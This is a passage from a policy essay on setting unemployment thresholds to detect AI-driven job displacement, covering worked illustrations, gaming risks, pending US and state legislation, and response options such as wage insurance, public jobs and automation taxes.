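A rise of 3 points means 180,000 more unemployed office workers and takes their unemployment rate to 6 per cent. That leaves some margin below 8 per cent, the national rate above which Davis and von Wachter found much larger losses per worker. But their figures are for whole economies, not one group of occupations. Another country could reasonably choose a threshold of 2 or 4 points.

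### Running it on three cases

| Case | Most exposed | Least exposed | Rise in the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession | 5% | 9% | −2 points | No alarm |
| Slow displacement, after 40 months | 7% | 5% | +4 points | Intolerable, if earnings confirm it |
| Hiring freeze | 3% | 5% | 0 | No alarm |

The rule correctly excludes an ordinary recession, because builders and waiters lose more jobs than office workers and the gap falls. But it could miss displacement during a recession, which is when firms have tended to automate most. If AI raised office unemployment to 6.5 per cent in the same recession, the gap would still be half a percentage point below its baseline.

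To repair this, an assessor can estimate what the recession alone would do. If past recessions raised unemployment in the most exposed group by half as much as in the least exposed group, then

expected rate = 3 + 0.5 × (rate in the least exposed group − 5).

When unemployment in the least exposed group is 9 per cent, the expected rate for office workers is 5 per cent. The actual rate is 6.5 per cent, which is 1.5 points higher and enough for a warning. A slump that mainly hit banks and software companies could still cause a false alarm, so a warning should lead to an investigation of the cause.

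In the slow case, AI raises office unemployment by 0.1 percentage points a month. The warning comes in month 13. The true rise reaches 3 points in month 30, but the confidence and persistence rules delay the finding until month 40, by which time another 60,000 people are out of work. The earnings check doesn't have to add to the delay, because in month 40 the assessor can check the earnings of people laid off around month 28. If those people have found new jobs at close to their old pay, the finding is delayed further.

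The delay does more damage if unemployment rises five times as fast. The warning then comes in month 5 and the finding of intolerable harm in month 13, when the true rise is already 6.5 points. An estimate of 4 points is about four standard errors above the limit, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and waiting for six readings adds little. A rule that skipped the wait once the estimate reached 4 points would give its finding in month 9. Less than a year would have passed since the first AI layoffs, so the assessor would have to use the pay of people who found work within the first few months.

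The rule fails completely in the hiring freeze. Employers take on 100,000 fewer young people in exposed occupations. As in the earlier example, 60,000 find other work, 20,000 stay at university and 20,000 look for a job. These job seekers have never had a job, so they belong to neither group. The earnings check doesn't count them either, because it covers people who were laid off, and nobody was.

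A separate indicator for new entrants would detect the freeze. Suppose 600,000 people reach working age each year. Normally, 200,000 start in exposed occupations at $40,000 a year, 280,000 start elsewhere at $28,000, and 120,000 earn nothing. The average income across all 600,000 is $26,400. In the freeze it falls to about $22,500, a drop of 15 per cent. Some of that drop is harmless, since an extra year at university may pay off later, but the whole drop is far too large to overlook.

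### Other faults and repairs

Grouping people by their last job has the same flaw that ended benefits early in Minnesota. If a laid-off clerk takes a warehouse job and loses it after two months, the survey counts her as an unemployed warehouse worker. The gap then narrows, even though she is worse off. Statisticians could instead group people by their main job over the previous five years.

The gap can also miss the harm if AI affects every occupation. If unemployment rises by four percentage points in both groups, the gap does not change. The same could happen on a smaller scale if displaced clerks compete for jobs as waiters. The threshold therefore needs a backstop that doesn't compare groups, such as a fall of two percentage points in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. This would not show that AI was the cause, but it would detect a general collapse in employment.

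Unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work, so a fall in unemployment alone should not end an alarm. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would end extra benefits only if unemployment had fallen and the share of people of prime working age with a job had risen. In its first tier, that share would have to rise by 0.2 percentage points over three months. An AI threshold could use the same test.

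### Gaming and revisions

A measure often becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. This is known as Goodhart's law. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that conflicts of interest could affect thresholds and that AI companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not. A company can't easily change national unemployment, but it could lobby over which occupations count as exposed. Suppose unemployment in the most exposed group is 7 per cent, and officials move 1 million clerks, whose rate is 12 per cent, out of that group. The rate for the remaining 5 million falls to 6 per cent without anyone finding a job, and the increase in the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, below the 3.4 needed for an intolerable finding.

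An independent statistical agency should therefore publish the list of occupations in advance. When AI improves and the list needs updating, the agency could calculate the gap with both the old and new lists for a year, to show how much of any change comes from the list. Governments can also distort the figures, for example by moving unemployed people onto short training courses so that they no longer count as looking for work. The employment backstop would limit what they gain from this.

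The threshold also has to specify whether it uses first estimates or revised figures. Revisions in the November 2026 report removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). First estimates are good enough for a warning, where speed matters most. Revised figures are better for the intolerable level, and the six-month persistence rule leaves time for some revisions to arrive.

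Officials will need to revise the number as evidence accumulates, and Raman and colleagues recommend starting with conservative thresholds that can change. But officials will be tempted to raise a threshold just as the economy approaches it. They could reduce that temptation by reviewing thresholds on fixed dates, publishing their reasons and not raising any threshold while a warning is in force.

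### Acting too early or too late

How much confidence to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act in a real crisis. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real crisis is greater than

F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a crisis does four times as much harm as a false alarm, a government should act once the probability of a crisis exceeds 20 per cent. If the action is only an inquiry, and missing a crisis does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary inquiry, 5 per cent is enough. If withholding a useful system by mistake would do as much harm as the crisis, the probability should be above 50 per cent. The illustration therefore uses a best estimate for a warning but requires more certainty at the intolerable level. Koessler and colleagues add that the margin of safety should be larger for irreversible harm, which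 favours acting earlier when displaced workers are unlikely to regain their former pay.

Even an accurate indicator gives many false alarms when real crises are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI jobs crisis in a given year, and the indicator detects 90 per cent of real crises but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. In 1,000 years, it would give 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so an alarm would have a slightly less than even chance of being correct. Under the formula, that chance amply justifies an inquiry, but it justifies withholding a system only if missing the crisis would do more harm than withholding the system by mistake.

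## Who decides, and what crossing a threshold would trigger

An alarm that is right about half the time can justify an inquiry, but someone must have the authority to open one. Raman and colleagues divide responsibility among three groups. Researchers and civil society estimate how severe harm to society would be, governments decide how much severity is acceptable, and developers keep their models below that level. Developers must also prove that they have done so, so regulators don't have to wait for harm to occur and then work out who caused it.

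Raman and colleagues oppose letting developers set the limit, because companies, public bodies and countries accept very different amounts of risk. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a threshold. For job loss, timing is a bigger difficulty than feasibility. A developer can switch off a bookkeeping system in an afternoon, but its customers may have dismissed their bookkeepers a year earlier.

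Placing the burden of proof on developers also works badly for job loss. A developer can try to show that its model won't help anyone make a pathogen, but it can't show that a country's job losses will stay below a national limit, because the total also depends on its rivals and on thousands of employers. Suppose a government will accept lasting losses for 100,000 workers, and five developers each show convincingly that their own model will cause 30,000. All five would pass, even though the total would be 150,000. The government could give each developer a share of the limit, but then a developer that took customers from a rival would use up its share without adding to the harm. It would be simpler for a statistical agency to measure the total and for developers to hand over what only they know, such as test results for unreleased models and which industries are buying.

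Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. For jobs, that position makes sense only if the limit is so high that no plausible saving would make up for the harm. At any lower limit, somebody has to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, and an elected legislature has a better claim to do that than a company or a panel of economists. Where the harm depends on how people use a model, Raman and colleagues expect governments to restrict particular uses or require mitigation rather than halt the model.

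### What employers have to report

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced in November 2025, would give the US government some of the data it lacks. Major companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs and displacement to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Congress has been slow to act on AI bills. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

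States have moved faster. Three now make employers disclose AI's part in layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York's layoff notices include a question about automation, and California's governor signed a similar requirement into law on 30 September 2026. The Californian law does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or which employers are covered, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the employment law firm Littler. Workers will therefore have no more time to prepare for a layoff, although the state will learn more about its cause.

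New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

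The New York bill covers hiring, which matters because the firms in the ADP payroll data cut young people's jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them, which layoff notices don't record. But the bill's reports are annual, so if a firm stops hiring graduates in January, the state may not find out until the following year. The quarterly reports in the Warner–Hawley bill would make a better early warning.

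Laws that ask employers to name the cause of a job cut share a weakness, since employers may not know the cause or may prefer not to admit it. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the reasons employers give. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is 21 per cent of the cuts the firm counted, but only about half a per cent of the American jobs lost in a typical eleven months. The firm also says insurers and makers of consumer products are now citing AI, as well as technology companies. Their statements are slightly better evidence of a real change, because an insurer gains less than a software company from looking advanced.

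Governments would learn more by asking for facts that an auditor can check, such as how many people a firm employs and hires in each occupation and which tasks it uses AI software for. A firm that lets 20 of its 300 support staff leave without replacing them would file no layoff notice, but its next quarterly return would show 280. Statisticians could then compare the firm with similar ones that had not bought the software, instead of relying on the employer's explanation for the decline.

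### Acting on models: the bills in Congress

A government can make developers release models in stages, or it can require a licence, limit how fast capabilities grow or order a pause. Three proposals in Congress would create some of these powers, but none was law in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

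Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

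The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not cover job loss. Much like California's SB 53, it defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident of a listed kind, so replacing clerks with software would not count.

The July text also directs assessors to weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its anticipated benefits. It doesn't define benefits, so a developer could include the wages its customers save by cutting jobs. The clerks' lost wages would not count against the model, because the bill does not treat economic harm as a catastrophic risk.

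The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also focus on safety. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, mentions public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, but not employment or market shares. Hashim and colleagues describe no economic test in any of the three bills.

Even so, the power to limit capability growth could matter for jobs, because slower displacement leaves fewer people out of work at any one time. Such a limit would slow displacement only partly, since employers could keep adopting models already on sale. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

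In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because the ban sets a capability threshold, it would prevent job losses caused by superintelligence but not those caused by a much less capable system that can handle most insurance claims.

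Developers have a financial interest in where Congress draws the line. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

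The effect of such a law would depend heavily on what counts as "damage". If lost wages counted, displacing 10,000 workers who each lost $100,000 would be enough to block a model, but no amount of unemployment would be enough if only property damage counted. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer the narrower definition. They also have an obvious reason to prefer help for workers, which taxpayers would mostly fund, over limits on what the companies can sell. Their arguments therefore deserve careful checking, though help for workers may still be the better policy.

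### A Californian proposal that named job loss

A proposed ballot measure in California came closest to tying orders against developers to economic harm. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) lists workforce displacement and concentration of power alongside safety risks, loss of human control and threats to democracy. It would have created a seven-member commission to oversee large developers with substantial research operations in the state. Oldham withdrew the measure in February 2026, so it never reached voters (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*).

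The commission could have issued an emergency order on substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of "catastrophic harm". It would have had to define this term to include severe economic disruption, using figures such as dollar losses, a percentage of California's output or a change in unemployment, and to separate sudden disruption from gradual transition. Oldham left the commission to set every economic figure. An interim definition gave numbers for other harms, such as ten deaths or 100 people in hospital, but did not cover economic disruption.

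An emergency order would have lasted 14 days, and the commission could have extended it for up to 60 more after a hearing. Those limits suit a cyberattack, which engineers may be able to stop within weeks. But a government would receive about two new monthly unemployment figures in 60 days, too few to tell whether the order had helped.

The commission could also have delayed a company's next advance in capability for up to 180 days, but only if that company's protections were inadequate and a competitor had already shown that better ones were feasible. It could never have delayed the whole industry. If one developer paid to retrain displaced clerks, for example, the commission could have delayed rivals that did not. This would have rewarded companies for doing better than their rivals, but it would not have limited the total harm. The commission could have delayed nobody if every developer's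 model displaced clerks and none had found a good way to help them.

Oldham's rules on compensation are stricter about causes than any other text discussed here. Before making a developer pay for displacement, the commission had to find that:

- the displacement had happened in California or was reasonably certain to happen;
- it was attributable to the adoption of the company's systems or very similar ones;
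- the company's contribution was not remote or speculative;
- the payment did not exceed the company's share of the cause.

If the commission charged a developer for predicted job losses that did not occur within three years, it had to refund or credit the money.

These rules are fair to developers but hard to apply. Suppose AI displaces 10,000 claims clerks and helping each of them costs $30,000, or $300 million in total. A developer that handles 40 per cent of insurers' AI use but receives 10 per cent of their AI spending might owe $120 million or $30 million, depending on how the commission measures its share. The proposal also exempted models whose weights anyone could download, although a covered company would have needed an assessment before releasing them. The law would not have applied at all to a developer whose main research site was outside California and which employed fewer than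 100 AI staff in the state. An insurer could have switched to such a developer's model and displaced the same clerks without anyone owing compensation.

### Helping workers

Support for workers avoids most of these problems, because a government can pay a displaced clerk without proving which model displaced her. Longer unemployment benefits are the simplest form of support, and they suit an automatic trigger, provided the trigger counts people already on an extension. Their main limit is that they stop when a worker takes any job, however badly paid.

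Wage insurance covers some of that remaining loss by paying part of the gap between the old wage and the new one. If a clerk's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000, a scheme that pays half the gap for two years would give her $7,500 a year. It needs no national threshold because her own drop in pay triggers it. It also gives her a reason to accept a new job sooner. But two years is short, given that displaced American men were still losing at least 10 per cent of their earnings a decade or more later.

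Retraining addresses one cause of those losses, because new jobs in a worker's old occupation often require skills she doesn't have. The results depend on choosing a skill that employers will still want when the course ends. A year-long course in bookkeeping software would be a poor choice if the next model could do the same work. Colleges could choose better if developers had to publish how their models perform in each occupation. Even then, a course would do less for a 58-year-old than for a 30-year-old, who has many more years to benefit from it.

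A basic income for everybody is harder to connect to a threshold. The imaginary country of 30 million workers might have 40 million adults, and giving each of them $12,000 a year would cost $480 billion. Paying the same amount only to the 180,000 extra unemployed office workers at the illustrative intolerable level would cost about $2.2 billion. A basic income makes more sense if paid work becomes scarce for most people. A government that wants the protection of shared ownership has to start before any alarm, because a public fund that buys shares in AI companies after their profits have soared will pay a high price for them.

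Gene Sperling advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy. In a November 2026 essay that Irwin and Brown summarise, he wrote that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on payments to compensate people for lost work. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs where needs are unmet, such as in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers in a tight labour market have several offers to choose from and can demand better pay and conditions.

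Some of the evidence on job loss supports Sperling. Displaced men in Sweden died at higher rates despite generous benefits, so cash may not repair everything that people lose with their work. Full employment would also do more than benefits to protect workers' bargaining power, and it would help young people who have never had a job. But an analyst who earned $50,000 and takes a public care job at $35,000 would still have a lasting loss of income, and she may not be suited to the work or willing to do it. Public jobs also take time to create, and the revenue to fund them may be small or arrive after the layoffs. If AI displaces many people but raises productivity only slightly, Sperling's plan would need money from elsewhere. A government could combine public jobs with wage insurance, which would make up part of the analyst's lost pay.

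### Acting on markets

Merger control can stop a dominant AI company from buying its rivals, but a company can also become dominant by winning customers. A government could then impose access duties, requiring the company to sell chips, computing or models to competitors on the same terms as to its own partners. It could also order separation, for example by forbidding a cloud company to own part of an AI developer. Access duties are easier to reverse, so they fit an early threshold better. Separation is slow, and splitting up a supplier while hospitals depend on it could cause the failure the government is trying to prevent.

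A regulator can respond more directly to dependence on one supplier. Suppose it runs a drill and finds that 20 per cent of hospitals can't switch to a backup within four hours. It could give those hospitals a year to find a second supplier or restore a way of working without AI, then repeat the drill. It would have to check that the backup doesn't run in the same data centres as the main system.

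Several politicians want AI companies or their customers to pay for the damage AI does to jobs. ESG Dive, a trade publication, reports that Sanders has called for a "robot tax" on companies that rely heavily on automation and AI, an end to tax incentives that favour automation over workers, and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that the largest AI companies contribute to an AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for training and a wider safety net.

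A small tax on automation would mostly prevent automation that displaces people for little gain. Suppose an employer could replace a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with software, and the government charges $6,000 for each job replaced. If the software costs $10,000, the employer still saves $44,000 and replaces the clerk. If it costs $55,000, the tax turns a $5,000 saving into a $1,000 loss, and the clerk keeps her job. The tax would be much harder to apply when a firm simply stops hiring, because nobody can point to the job that software replaced. A tax on every use of AI would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on an accountant who uses a chatbot to work faster.

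Taxing profits interferes less with how people use AI, but profits do not always go to the companies whose AI displaces workers. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a profit tax would have raised nothing from one of the most important developers. Nvidia is very profitable, but a fund for workers that depended on taxing it would need chip prices to stay high.

### Matching the trigger to the response

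These pairings are judgements about which indicator should start each response.

| Response | What should start it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access to a new model | A capability test before release | Employers can use rival or older models |
| Longer unemployment benefit | The warning level, automatically | Leaves out people who have never had a job |
| Wage insurance | Each worker's own drop in pay | Usually ends before the loss does |
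| Public jobs and traineeships | A fall in employment, or in new entrants' average income | Slow to set up |
| Second suppliers for essential services | A failed drill | The backup may share the same data centres |
| A pause for all developers | The intolerable level, plus evidence that new models would add to the harm | Comes late, and may not reach foreign developers |

A lagging indicator such as unemployment is a suitable trigger for income support because it measures the harm that the payments relieve. A release decision has to come before anybody has used the model, so unemployment figures can guide it only by showing what earlier models did. A capability test can guide that decision, and external auditors could run one. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, so at least some of what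 independent testing requires will soon be in place.

A pause by one developer would achieve little if rivals sold equally good systems, since it would save a bookkeeper's job only until customers switched. It would achieve more if the developer were well ahead. If only one company's model could run a finance department, a six-month pause by that company would delay job losses by six months, or less if a rival caught up sooner.

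### From a warning to the first payment or order

The illustration with two threshold levels can show how long each response would take. In its faster version, AI raises unemployment among the country's 6 million most exposed workers by 0.5 percentage points a month, or 30,000 more people out of work each month. This timeline assumes that the statistical agency publishes each month's figures a month later, an inquiry takes three months, and developers have one month to respond before a pause begins.

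| Month | What happens | Extra unemployed office workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first layoffs | 30,000 |
| 5 | The third reading in a row passes the warning level | 150,000 |
| 6 | The agency publishes it, and longer benefits become available automatically | 180,000 |
| 9 | The inquiry finds that AI is the main cause, and the regulator orders staged access for new models | 270,000 |
| 13 | The first extended payments go out, and the data reach the intolerable level | 390,000 |
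| 14 | The agency publishes the finding, and the regulator proposes a pause | 420,000 |
| 15 | The pause begins | 450,000 |

The payments arrive on time. The country pays ordinary unemployment benefit for a year, so somebody who lost her job at the start of month 1 doesn't need the extension until month 13. Even if ordinary benefit lasted 26 weeks, as in most American states, it would run out around the end of month 6, just as the extension became available.

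If parliament had to pass a new law instead, the same person could wait much longer. Suppose members start work when they see the warning in month 6 and take a year to agree, and the payments then take three more months to set up. The money would start in month 21, after she had spent eight months without benefit.

The automatic rule works less well when displacement is slow. If unemployment rises by 0.1 points a month, the warning comes in month 13 and the agency publishes it in month 14, so people laid off at the start would go at least one month without benefit. If ordinary benefit lasts only 26 weeks, the gap would be more than seven months. The gap would affect far fewer people, at 6,000 a month, and the government could backdate their payments.

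The pause comes late in every version. By month 15, 450,000 more office workers are unemployed, and a ban on new models doesn't make employers give up software they have already installed. Lowering the threshold would save some time, but the government could save much more by acting on a test of what the model can do. Suppose the developer had to report three months before release that its model could do most of a payroll clerk's work, and employers then needed six months after release to reorganise. The government would have nine months before the first layoffs, enough time to arrange staged access and prepare training places. Some reports would not be followed by layoffs, so the government's first response should be inexpensive and easy to undo.

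### Objections to acting

The earlier example of a $60,000 clerk gives a rough estimate of the cost of delaying a useful system. Once she has been replaced by $10,000 software and has found a new job at $45,000, society is $35,000 a year better off, so a six-month delay costs $17,500 for each such worker. But if slower change means that fewer people compete for the same openings, she may find work sooner, and each month cut from her search adds $3,750 of output. The delay covers its cost if it shortens her search by about five months. That is unlikely in a healthy labour market, where people usually find work in about five months anyway, but plausible in a crisis that would otherwise leave them unemployed for a year or more. The calculation treats a dollar gained by a shareholder as equal to a dollar lost by a clerk, and anyone who gives more weight to the clerk would accept a longer delay.

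Foreign competition is a strong objection to limits on models. The four large American developers handled only 23 per cent of the text on the OpenRouter marketplace by July 2026, so its customers would have had many alternatives if all four had paused. A government can avoid this problem by regulating employers, for example with a longer notice period before layoffs, because such rules apply whichever country the model comes from. Exporters would still complain that foreign rivals could automate more freely, but hospitals, councils and most shops would have less reason to complain because their competitors are mainly local. The objection hardly applies to income support, which does not restrict AI.

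The cost of support depends on how narrowly a government targets it. At the warning level in the illustration, 60,000 more office workers are unemployed. Paying all of them benefits of $20,000 a year for six extra months would cost $600 million, or $20 for each of the country's 30 million workers. Many would find work before they needed the extension, so the actual cost would be lower, and tolerable even if the warning turned out to be a false alarm. Public jobs for the same people would cost more but would also provide care or teaching.

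Political reversal is harder to answer. Raman and colleagues note that the new US administration, on the day it took office, 20 January 2025, rescinded an executive order that used computing power to pick out models for extra oversight. A legislature can also repeal any trigger, and it will face the most pressure to do so when the trigger is about to cost somebody money. Automatic benefits have some protection, because opponents must win a vote to stop payments that people already expect. When Congress had to vote to continue emergency benefits, it let them lapse seven times in a decade. Orders against developers lack that protection, because the companies that lose money know they are losing it, while many of the workers who would keep their jobs never learn that they were at risk.
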